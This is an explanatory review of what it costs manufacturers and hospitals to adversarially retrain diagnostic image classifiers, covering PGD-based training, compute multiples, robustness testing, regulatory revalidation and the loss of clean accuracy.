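# The cost of adversarially retraining hospital AI, and why clinical regulation makes it hard to adopt

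## What is adversarial training, and who would have to retrain a hospital's model?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers alter training inputs so that the model gets them wrong, then train it to get them right. In medicine the method mainly concerns diagnostic software, which analyses an X-ray, a CT scan or a heart trace and reports a likely disease. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, describe AI devices that detect tumours and abnormal heart rhythms as a routine part of clinical practice. AdvaMed's *AI/ML Enabled Medical Devices ARE Regulated by FDA* (2025), a fact sheet from a device industry body, counts more than 1,200 such devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised since 1995.

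Many of these products use neural networks, which can misdiagnose an image if someone makes small, deliberate changes to it. To protect a product already on sale, the manufacturer has to change its model. The result may legally be a changed medical device, so the expense goes well beyond computing time.

### One altered X-ray

A neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, divide the work into two phases, training and inference. In training, software adjusts the weights until the network maps images to their correct labels. In inference, the trained network reads new patients' images. The attacks discussed here happen during inference, when an attacker alters the image without changing the model.

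In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network with 50 layers, on nearly 200,000 chest X-rays. They then added a faint pattern of noise to a radiograph. No pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about half of one grey level in an ordinary 256-level image. A person cannot see the difference, yet changes this small misled the network. An input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example.

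The pattern looks like noise, but the attacker calculates it. For each pixel value, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, and changes the value in that direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels has 150,528 such values. If each moves by a small amount ε in its harmful direction, the loss rises by approximately ε times the sum of its absolute sensitivities to all of them. Random noise of the same strength raises the loss through some values and lowers it through others, so most of the effect cancels.

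That ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the defender assumes an attacker will make to any pixel. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of the brightness range. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) used budgets from 2/255, which they call near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which is clearly visible.

Very small changes seem to be enough to fool a network that reads medical images. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked a ResNet-50 that separated chest X-rays showing a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from normal ones. The network classified 93.99% of unaltered images correctly. A strong attack cut its accuracy to 0.56% at a budget of 0.3/255 and to zero at 1/255. Ma and colleagues contrast this with everyday photographs, where attacks often need more than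 8/255. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the attacks on photographs had to produce one particular wrong label, while any error counted as a success on the X-rays.

The network's clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, is 93.99%. Its robust accuracy, measured on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget, is zero. Readers can't interpret a robust accuracy without knowing the attack and the budget.

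### What the attacker knows

To calculate the harmful direction for each pixel exactly, an attacker needs the model's weights. This is called the white-box setting. *LatAtk*, a paper on attacks against medical images, describes it as one where the attacker knows the training set, the architecture and the parameters. In the black-box setting, the attacker has none of this access to the target. A common workaround is to train or obtain a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to create an attack image, and send that image in the hope that it fools the real system too.

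An attack designed on a substitute model often works on the target model too. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built a pneumothorax classifier with a clean accuracy of 94.9%. A white-box attack, which uses the target's weights, reduced its accuracy to 0% with a budget of 0.02. A black-box attack, which uses a substitute instead, reduced it to 15.1%. A skin-cancer classifier was more accurate under the black-box attack, at 37.9%. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps a little. It would probably help more in practice, because the substitute had the same architecture as the target, which an outsider would have to guess. Finlayson and colleagues think the guess is easy, because nearly all the successful published systems adapt one of a small set of standard networks. These are all laboratory results, and they don't show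 whether anyone attacks hospitals in this way.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that calculation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

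Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss, and δ the perturbation, which can change each pixel by at most ε. The inner problem is to find, for each image, the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss. The outer problem is to find the parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. An attacker solves only the inner problem, while a defender has to solve it repeatedly to make progress on the outer one.

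The standard method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small harmful steps in place of a single large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right)$$

The gradient ∇ shows which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error, α is the step size, and Π brings any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed amount back within the limit.

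Han and colleagues used batches of 64 X-rays, a budget of 0.005 (the most any pixel could change), and ten attack steps of 0.0025 each. In each training step, the computer first holds the network's weights fixed and attacks the X-rays. It runs an X-ray through the network, calculates the loss, and works backwards to find which way each pixel should move to make the diagnosis worse. It moves every pixel by 0.0025 and repeats the calculation on the new image, because the harmful directions shift as the image changes. A pixel that began at 0.400 might go to 0.4025 and then to 0.405, which is the limit. If the next step takes it to 0.4075, the program returns it to 0.405. The program uses the remaining steps to search within these limits for a more damaging combination of pixel changes.

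After ten rounds of attack, the program trains the network on the altered X-rays, adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The X-rays keep their true labels, because an imperceptible change to the image doesn't change whether the patient has a collapsed lung. Mądry and colleagues replace the original images with the attacked ones, while Han and colleagues calculate the loss on both. The program has to run a new attack on each batch, because a perturbation that caused errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones. These repeated attacks account for the extra computation.

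Adjusting a model to one attacked image is not guaranteed to reduce the worst-case loss over all permitted changes. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, under which the direction that lowers the loss at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. They concede that the theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and that PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Their support comes from experiments. The loss under attack fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the attacks all ended at similar losses, with none far higher than the rest.

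Adversarial training gives partial protection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes, their network's robust accuracy was 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, which they considered far from satisfactory. Small networks did worse, and some learned nothing from the training and gave every image the same label. Medical results can look better. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), adversarial training cut the success rate of one family of attacks on a classification task to 7%, but the images came from a phantom, a manufactured test object that varies much less than real patients do.

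The formula also covers only the changes that its designers chose to permit. Finlayson and colleagues pasted a conspicuous patch onto chest X-rays, which altered a small area by a large amount, and brought white-box accuracy to 0% without keeping to any per-pixel budget. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) considers a subtler attack, in which the altered image is still a plausible radiograph, and notes that earlier comparisons had found some vulnerability left after adversarial training. A manufacturer that retrains against a budget of 1/255 gets protection against changes of roughly that size, and has to decide whether those are the attacks worth paying to stop.

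### From the manufacturer to the hospital

The manufacturer of a commercial diagnostic model is legally responsible for the device and is usually also the vendor. It gathers images, often from several hospitals, and pays specialists to label them. Labeling is a large part of the investment. Kulkarni and colleagues, two of whom worked for a vendor, call annotation by qualified radiologists exorbitantly expensive in many cases. They cite a study of chest radiographs in which radiologists agreed on 41.8% of readings at first and on 96.8% after adjudication. After training, the manufacturer fixes the weights, tests the model and assembles the evidence that it is safe for its intended use.

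That evidence goes to a regulator or an assessor. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. UCLA Law explains that manufacturers of many devices in the middle class can use the 510(k) pathway, by showing that their device is similar to one the agency has already cleared. AdvaMed reports that most AI devices reached the market by this route. In the European Union, a manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment before sale. For many devices, this involves a notified body, an organisation that member states designate to examine devices.

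The regulator normally authorises a finished model. In a discussion paper on AI software, the FDA said the algorithms it had cleared were typically "locked" before marketing, and that changes beyond the original authorisation would likely need its review. A manufacturer can get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which Healthcare Dive describes as a new regulatory framework.

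The hospital is the party least able to retrain the model. It usually receives a program that accepts an image and returns a result, while the manufacturer keeps the weights and the training set. This rules out adversarial training, because each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient of the loss, which can't be computed without the weights. A hospital that wants to defend a purchased model has the same access to it as a black-box attacker. Even with the weights, the hospital would need a large set of labelled images, and most hospitals could not match the manufacturer's.

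The law is a further obstacle. According to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, an EU health institution that itself makes such a change to a device takes on the responsibilities of a manufacturer. It would have to prove the device's safety and performance, perhaps without the original's technical documentation. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, the handbook that contains the chapter, describes a workaround in which the original manufacturer opens its master file to the notified body. The hospital may then also need a quality agreement with that manufacturer and a system for monitoring updates to the original product. All of this depends on the vendor's cooperation, and a vendor willing to cooperate that much could more easily retrain the model itself.

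Hospitals have some control over how a purchased model behaves. A user can, for instance, lower the factory-set threshold for reporting disease, which catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model remains vulnerable to attack.

A hospital that built its own model has the weights, the training images and the people who wrote the code, so it can start retraining without asking anyone outside. Han and colleagues, several of them at University Hospital Aachen, ran their experiments on a machine with three Nvidia Titan RTX graphics cards, which a university hospital can afford. But they were doing research on public datasets. A hospital that uses its own model on patients also has to show that each new version is safe, and it has no vendor to do the work. Finlayson and colleagues observe that hospitals tend to rely on physician-researchers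 to develop such systems, and that few of them have strong computational training.

### Three bills

Retraining therefore has three separate costs. The first is computation, meaning the machines that generate the attacks and update the weights. The second is revalidation and review, which includes testing the changed model again to show that it still performs safely for its intended use, along with any new submission to a regulator. The third is installing the new version in working hospitals.

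The costs of computation, revalidation and installation grow in different ways. A manufacturer pays for computation once per retraining, however many customers it has. It pays for revalidation once per version, and for review in each jurisdiction that requires it. Installation is a new cost at every site, which the manufacturer and hospital split under the sales contract. A hospital with its own model pays all three costs and can spread them only over its own patients.

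The retrained model also has to be installed, and Finlayson and colleagues describe medical software as part of large proprietary systems that are slow and expensive to update. They give the example of moving to a newer edition of the international disease codes, which by one estimate cost major health centres up to $20 million each and could take 15 years. Hospitals use those codes throughout their records and billing, so replacing one image classifier should cost far less, and the example is better evidence of delay than of cost. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, also consider diagnostic systems unlikely to receive updates. The burden is uneven too. In comments to the FDA reported by 24x7, the American Hospital Association said that limited infrastructure and resources could hold back AI devices, particularly at rural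 hospitals and those serving poorer patients.

### An invented product for the calculations

Vendors rarely publish what this costs them, so the estimates that follow use a hypothetical product, a ResNet-50 classifier for chest X-rays. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three channels, with the grey image copied into each channel. Its manufacturer trained it on about 200,000 images. Ordinary training took an assumed 10 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. A single vendor sells the classifier to many hospitals, which have neither its weights nor its training data.

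The design stays close to published research. Han and colleagues trained the same network on 191,027 X-rays at a slightly higher resolution, 256 by 256, and Ma and colleagues used the same input size as this design, 224 by 224 by three. The figure of 10 GPU-hours doesn't come from published research. It was chosen to make the multiplication easy, and a real product could need several times as much.

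The product's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of every 100 patients who have the disease. Sensitivity is a better measure than accuracy because most patients who have a chest X-ray do not have the disease. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, a classifier is right on 85 of 100 scans but misses five of the ten abnormal ones. The pneumothorax classifier that Ma and colleagues attacked may have had a similar flaw. Its accuracy was 93.99%, but it scored only 61% on a measure of how well it ranked diseased images above healthy ones, on which guessing would score 50%.

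## How much more computation does adversarial training need?

Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes roughly eight or nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Almost all the extra computation goes into generating the attacks, so the multiple depends mainly on the number of steps. The resulting cost is small for a chest X-ray classifier like the hypothetical product, but large when the model processes whole 3D scans or when a developer tries to match the best published robustness.

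### Counting passes through the network

The forward pass, in which the network takes an image and calculates an answer, is a convenient unit of computation. Training also needs a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the layers to find the gradients. At each layer, the program calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights and on its input. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as running the layer forward, so an ordinary training step takes about as much as three forward passes.

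An attack step takes less computation than a training step because the weights stay fixed, so the program can skip their gradients. Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as two forward passes.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) applied this accounting to a common recipe with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss function. TRADES compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image, which lets a developer balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The ten attack steps take as much computation as 20 forward passes, and the attack needs one more pass on the clean image for comparison. Calculating the loss takes two forward passes, one for each version of the image, and the backward pass over both versions is equivalent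 to four more. The total is 27 forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary training step, so the recipe needs nine times as much computation. A software counter of arithmetic operations gave the same total.

Plain PGD training, which learns only from the attacked images, is slightly cheaper. With K attack steps it needs 2K forward passes for the attack and three for the update, so its cost relative to ordinary training is

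$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

With ten steps that comes to 23/3, or about 7.7. This agrees with the count of 27 passes for TRADES, because plain adversarial training skips the extra clean pass and three of the six passes in the final update, leaving 23. Han and colleagues trained on clean and attacked X-rays together, which adds three passes to plain adversarial training and makes the multiple (2K+6)/3, slightly below the (2K+7)/3 for TRADES.

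| Attack steps (K) | Attacked images only | Clean and attacked images | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 15.7 |

These multiples apply to one training step. They hold for a whole training run only if adversarial training needs about as many steps as ordinary training and the GPU spends most of its time running the neural network rather than waiting for data.

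### The bill for the hypothetical product

If ordinary training takes 10 GPU-hours, as assumed, ten-step adversarial training would take 77 GPU-hours in its plain form and 90 with TRADES. Rental prices vary by card, provider and contract. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, one ordinary run would cost $30 and one TRADES run $270. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, the TRADES run would cost $900.

A manufacturer will need more than one training run, though, because it has to choose a perturbation budget, a learning rate (how far the weights move at each update) and a balance between clean and robust accuracy. Settings that suit ordinary training may not suit adversarial training. Suppose the manufacturer tries five perturbation budgets with four learning rates each, then trains the chosen version five more times to see how much the results vary. Those 25 runs would take 2,250 GPU-hours and cost $6,750,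 compared with 250 GPU-hours and $750 for 25 runs of ordinary training.

Five final runs is realistic. The CT phantom study, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into five parts and trains five models, each tested on a different part. Research programmes can be much bigger: Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 training runs, and their experiments together used roughly ten times as much computation as their best model did.

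The delay may matter more than the money. On a machine with three graphics cards, like the one Han and colleagues used, the adversarial programme's 2,250 GPU-hours take 31 days, compared with three and a half days for the ordinary programme. If the product's baseline were 100 GPU-hours instead of ten, the adversarial programme would cost $67,500 and occupy the same machine for ten months. A company would rent more cards to finish sooner, but a hospital research group may not have the budget for that.

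### What researchers have measured

The clearest check on the formula comes from a study outside diagnosis. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) trained a small network to remove noise from photographs. Ordinary training took 3.0 GPU-hours, and adversarial training with three attack steps took 9.7, which is 3.2 times as long. The formula gives a ratio of 3.0. Both kinds of training needed roughly 600 passes through the data, so in this case the computation per step was a good guide to the total.

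Dong and colleagues timed several medical imaging tasks on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. In the classification tasks, a ResNet-18 graded diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs or identified types of skin lesion. In the segmentation tasks, a U-Net marked which pixels belonged to a lesion or a lung. The times are for one epoch, meaning one pass through the training images.

| Task | Ordinary | Adversarial | Multiple |
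|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from photographs, whole run (Krainovic and colleagues) | 3.0 hours | 9.7 hours | 3.2 |
| Classifying retinal photographs (Dong and colleagues) | 16.2 s | 53.5 s | 3.3 |
| Classifying skin lesions (Dong and colleagues) | 17.3 s | 65.1 s | 3.8 |
| Outlining skin lesions (Dong and colleagues) | 13.8 s | 148.5 s | 10.8 |
| Outlining lungs on X-rays (Dong and colleagues) | 14.4 s | 155.0 s | 10.8 |

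A hundred epochs of adversarial training take only about an hour and a half on the retinal photographs and a little over four hours on the lung X-rays. According to the survey's discussion, adversarial training can require up to dozens of times as much computation as ordinary training, which is well above any ratio in the survey's own timings.

Adversarial training multiplies training time by three times as much for segmentation as for classification, which is harder to explain. Dong and colleagues don't state how many attack steps they used in training. The retinal training set has only 960 photographs, and 16.2 seconds per epoch is slow for a small network on an A100, so reading, rotating and flipping the photographs probably took much of that time. The program does this work once per epoch whether or not it attacks the images, which lowers the multiple. The classification multiples would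 correspond to about four attack steps if the GPU did nothing but run the network, but ten steps would fit the timings exactly if the other work took 10.6 seconds of each epoch.

The segmentation multiple of 10.8 is higher than the formula gives for ten steps. It would fit about 15 steps, or ten steps in a program that calculates the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them. Each step in such a program would take as much computation as three forward passes, so the multiple would be K + 1, or 11. Calculating these unused gradients can therefore add over 40% to the computation needed for ten-step training without making the model any more robust.

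The choice between published methods has less effect on training time. Dong and colleagues timed five kinds of adversarial training on the classification tasks, and the slowest took only about 16% longer than plain PGD training.

### Why one medical paper reports only 1.8 times

*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that adversarial training multiplied training time by about 1.8 for a ResNet-50 that classifies skin lesions. A small number of attack steps would explain this. One step gives a multiple of 1.7, and one of the paper's two attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses a single step. The paper doesn't give the number of steps for the other attack, PGD. Slow data loading could also hide some of the added computation. With the loading time estimated above for the retinal photographs, three or four steps would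 give a multiple of 1.8.

The figure is weak evidence, since the paper gives no timings to support it. The attack experiment it describes used Nightshade, a tool that corrupts the images a model learns from, which is a different threat from altering a patient's image after training. The paper also reports that adversarial training cut the success of attacks on finished models by 58%, but it doesn't describe how those attacks were run. A manufacturer that plans for 1.8 times the computation is in effect assuming a one-step attack, and one-step training can fail badly.

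### Testing robustness also costs computation

After training, the manufacturer has to attack the model again to measure its robust accuracy. Weak attacks are fast but make the model look more robust than it is. On the retinal photographs, Dong and colleagues needed 0.6 seconds to generate attacks with FGSM and 22.6 seconds with PGD. AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, took 738.6 seconds, about 33 times as long as PGD. On skin lesions, AutoAttack took 1,464 seconds and PGD took 40.3.

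The slower test, AutoAttack, is sometimes necessary because PGD can overstate a model's robustness, and a developer can't know beforehand whether it will. HAT, one of the training methods in the survey, produced a multi-class retinal model with a robust accuracy of 11.3% under PGD at a budget of 8/255, but only 1.7% under AutoAttack. For the model from plain PGD training, the two tests gave similar results, 30.0% and 28.3%.

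If those times cover the 240 retinal photographs that the survey didn't train on, AutoAttack needs about three seconds per image. At that rate, testing the hypothetical product on 20,000 X-rays would take about 17 hours. The actual time would be somewhat longer, because the product's ResNet-50 is larger than the survey's ResNet-18. Testing all 25 models from the tuning programme this way would add more than 400 GPU-hours.

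Developers can save most of this computation by choosing between models with an attack that needs less of it, and running AutoAttack only on the last few candidates. Similarly, Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack to compare most of their models and kept AutoAttack for their main results. The PGD attack gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. These tests measure only resistance to attack, and revalidation is an additional step.

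### What makes the bill larger

Most factors that increase the computation needed for ordinary training increase it for adversarial training by the same multiple. Resolution is the simplest example. The computation in an image network grows roughly with the number of pixels, so doubling the width and height of an X-ray quadruples it. At 448 by 448 pixels, the hypothetical product would need 40 GPU-hours for ordinary training and 360 with TRADES. At 1,024 by 1,024, it would need about 210 and 1,900. The CT phantom study reduced its images from 512 to 256 pixels a side to save computation. A manufacturer has to be careful about doing the same, because a small nodule or a fine fracture may disappear from the smaller image.

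A network for three-dimensional scans that reads 100 CT slices at once, each at the hypothetical product's resolution, needs at least 100 times as much computation per patient. With the same number of patients, one ordinary run would take 1,000 GPU-hours and one TRADES run 9,000, or $27,000. The 25-run programme would cost $675,000. Labelled scan collections are usually much smaller than X-ray collections, which lowers these figures, but for these scans the ninefold increase could change a manufacturer's plans.

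Memory is less of a problem than time, because the attack steps run one after another and the program can discard each step's intermediate results before starting the next. Krainovic and colleagues measured 9,971 MiB (about 10 gigabytes) of GPU memory for adversarial training, 5% more than the 9,523 MiB for ordinary training. TRADES may need considerably more, because its final update keeps the clean and attacked versions of each image in memory at the same time. A developer whose GPU memory is already full, as is common with 3D scans, would then have to use smaller batches or more GPUs.

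Larger networks also tend to be more robust after adversarial training. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a large network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, and MobileNetV2, which is small enough for mobile devices, in the same way. On retinal photographs with a budget of 8/255, the large network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.5% and the small one's was 24.2%. A manufacturer whose product uses a compact network may therefore have to pay for a larger one as well as for generating the attacks used in training, and the larger network would cost more to run on every patient. If the network stays the same size, adversarial training doesn't add to the cost of reading an image, because it changes only the weights.

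More training data also helps, but the computation it requires can grow almost without limit. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images each and fitted equations that predict robustness from the size of the network and the quantity and quality of the data. They used CIFAR-10, the collection of small everyday photographs, with a budget of 8/255. They trained their best model on 500 million artificial images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, which in 2024 was about three points above the previous best.

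A GPU that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 2,800 hours for that much computation, at a cost of about $8,300. But CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. An X-ray of 224 by 224 has 49 times as many, so the same recipe would take about 136,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $400,000 for one run. It would also need 500 million convincing artificial X-rays. These estimates are rough, since X-rays vary less than everyday photographs, and Bartoldson and colleagues want their findings tested on other data and networks.

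Their equations also predict that adding computation eventually stops helping. Robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. It levels off partly because an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change what a tiny photograph shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model had misclassified, and the team judged that 727 were no longer recognisable as their original subject. The team did, however, match the previous best robustness with 20% less training computation by choosing the sizes of the network and dataset together.

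### Cheaper ways to train the whole model

Most attempts to reduce the computation target the attack steps, which account for most of it. One shortcut is to generate the adversarial examples once, add them to the training set and train normally, but stored examples go out of date as the model's weights change. The CT phantom study tested a version of this, repeatedly retraining the model on attacks against its previous version, and found no gain in robustness.

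Another shortcut is to replace the calculated attack with random noise, which takes almost no computation to generate. Krainovic and colleagues found that this took the same 3.0 GPU-hours as ordinary training and made networks that remove noise from photographs about as robust as adversarial training did. It also helped with reconstructing knee MRI scans, though less than adversarial training. For classifiers, which don't produce images as these networks do, Krainovic and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed, and one re-examination found only small gains compared with those from adversarial training.

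**Reusing gradients.** "Free" adversarial training uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. The program keeps the same batch for several rounds. In each round, it runs one forward and one backward pass, then updates the weights and the perturbation. If it repeats each batch eight times and makes one-eighth as many passes through the dataset, the total computation is close to that of ordinary training, or about 10 GPU-hours for the hypothetical product. However, each round improves the perturbation by only one step, and the weights have already changed by the next round. Training also makes fewer passes through the dataset, so the developer may have to lengthen it, which would offset part of the saving.

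**Attacking in a single step.** The program can instead start from a random point within the budget and take one large step, which brings the multiple down to 1.7. Single-step attacks are much weaker than PGD. Dong and colleagues tested an unprotected model that sorted retinal photographs into two groups, and found that FGSM at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 24.2%, while PGD reduced it to zero. Training on the weaker attack can still give good robustness, but it sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the model's accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly collapses, often to nearly zero, while its accuracy against the single-step attack stays high. This happens because the network has adjusted to the one large step. The gradient at the starting point no longer leads to the most harmful changes nearby, but an attack that takes several small steps can still find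 them.

A developer who tests only with the attack used in training won't notice the collapse. The developer can catch it by running a short PGD attack on a few hundred held-out images after each epoch, and can go back to the last good version if robust accuracy drops. The check takes little computation compared with training, but after a collapse the developer may have to restart training with different settings.

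**Attacking only some of the images.** Many training images are easy for the model, and attacking them may teach it little. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked only a quarter of each batch. Their better method picks images at random, with higher odds for those near the decision boundary, where the correct class scores close to the highest-scoring wrong class. It attacks the chosen images with ten PGD steps and trains on the rest unaltered. On CIFAR-10 the robust accuracy was 40.25%, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image and 30.23% when they chose the quarter purely at random.

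The method cut training time by only 22%, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, although the paper calls this nearly a twofold reduction. Counting passes suggests that it should save about 60%, so the GPU was probably spending much of its time on work other than the attacks, or running below capacity on the small attacked batches. The results also need confirmation. The experiments covered only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the paper lists AutoAttack among its tests but includes no AutoAttack results in its accuracy tables. The comparison model, trained on attacks against every image, was also weaker than the one Mądry and colleagues had reported eight years earlier, which reached 45.8% accuracy against a shorter attack.

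Dong and colleagues found little research on any of these faster methods in medical imaging. Developers can also reduce computation by updating only a small share of the parameters, but the attack still has to run through the whole network at every step, so the largest part of the computation remains.

### When computation is the obstacle

Computation is a small expense for a vendor with an ordinary X-ray classifier. The full tuning programme costs less than $10,000 at the assumed price, however many hospitals buy the product. Ten-step training is the better choice for this vendor, because single-step training would save only about 60 GPU-hours, or $180, per run, and the vendor would have to guard against a sudden failure in a safety-related product.

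A university hospital or small research group with one graphics card would need 94 days to run the same programme, and would have to repeat much of it whenever it changed the model. Even specialists have limited computing power. Dong and colleagues had an A100 but used only 10,000 of the 112,120 images in a public chest X-ray collection, citing their computational budget. For such groups, the methods that need less computation are worth trying, provided that the group tests the finished model with a strong attack.

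The cost of computation can prevent even a well-funded manufacturer from using adversarial training if its product reads 3D scans, or if it wants robustness close to the best laboratory results. One training run can then cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and tuning multiplies that cost. The manufacturer can spend less by using a smaller network and defending against a smaller range of attacks, but the product will be less robust.

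## How much diagnostic accuracy is lost, and what does it take to check?

In published medical tests, adversarial training has changed accuracy on unaltered images by anything from a gain of two or three percentage points to a loss of about 12. The loss tends to be smaller when the training set is large and the perturbation budget is small, but the evidence isn't consistent enough for a manufacturer to predict its own product's loss, so it has to measure it. For the hypothetical chest X-ray classifier, ruling out a loss of more than two points takes over a thousand X-rays of people with the disease, and would probably cost several times as much as the computing.

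### Why a robust model can be less accurate

A network learns any pattern in its training images that helps it predict the label. Some are signs that a radiologist would recognise, such as the edge of a collapsed lung. Others are faint textures that people can't see or interpret but that occur more often with one diagnosis than with another. Researchers call a pattern, or feature, robust if it still indicates the right class after a small adversarial perturbation, and non-robust if the perturbation can make it indicate a different class. A model trained the ordinary way uses both. Adversarial training discourages the model from relying on non-robust features by repeatedly showing it images in which they have been altered to indicate the wrong class, so the model loses the diagnostic information they carried.

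A small attack raises a model's loss roughly in proportion to how sensitive the loss is to pixel values, so adversarial training works like ordinary training with a penalty on that sensitivity. The model reduces the penalty by responding less to small changes anywhere in the image, including those that are the only sign of disease in some patients. Han and colleagues call this over-smoothing.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested how much diagnostic information the non-robust features carry in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They trained a network on each of five public datasets, including microscope images of tissue, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each training image the network classified correctly, they picked a random class and used 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 to alter the image so that the network assigned it that class. They then relabelled the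 image with the random class. A specialist would see ordinary images with meaningless labels, and only the non-robust features matched those labels.

A second network trained on these images still did far better than chance on unaltered test images with their true labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for each class) was 59.24% on the tissue images, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would score 50%.

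Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, using TRADES with ten attack steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Balanced accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, including from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue images and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, while that of the ordinary networks fell to almost zero.

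The adversarially trained networks were also more accurate under most ordinary image damage. On test images with blur, noise, altered contrast or heavy compression, adversarial training raised average balanced accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% for tissue and from 27.72% to 60.90% for retinal scans. Pneumonia X-rays were the exception. An adversarially trained model that loses accuracy on its manufacturer's test set might therefore lose less, or even gain accuracy, at a hospital with different equipment.

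That is still a hypothesis, because the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels and the damage was artificial. Mouton and colleagues also point out that including such damage in ordinary training might have narrowed the gap. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that X-ray classifiers with adversarial training alone remained sensitive to a change in contrast.

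### Large losses, small losses and one gain

In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, a ResNet-18 for detecting diabetic eye disease lost 12.5 points of clean accuracy, but a chest X-ray classifier for 14 diseases improved. They measured the X-ray classifier by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5.

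*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller losses on microscope images of tumours. The study trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and two types of stomach cancer, and tested them on patients from other hospitals. Each arrow in the table runs from the ordinary model's result to the adversarially trained model's, and the attack is PGD at the budget used in training.

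| Task and measure | Training set | Budget | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, accuracy (Dong and colleagues) | 960 images | 8/255 | 71.3% → 58.8% | 0% → 43.3% |
| Chest diseases, AUROC (Dong and colleagues) | 8,000 images | 4/255 | 0.710 → 0.736 | 0.140 → 0.517 |
| Kidney cancer, AUROC (Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues) | 897 patients | 0.38/255 | 0.960 → 0.954 | 0.429 → 0.932 |
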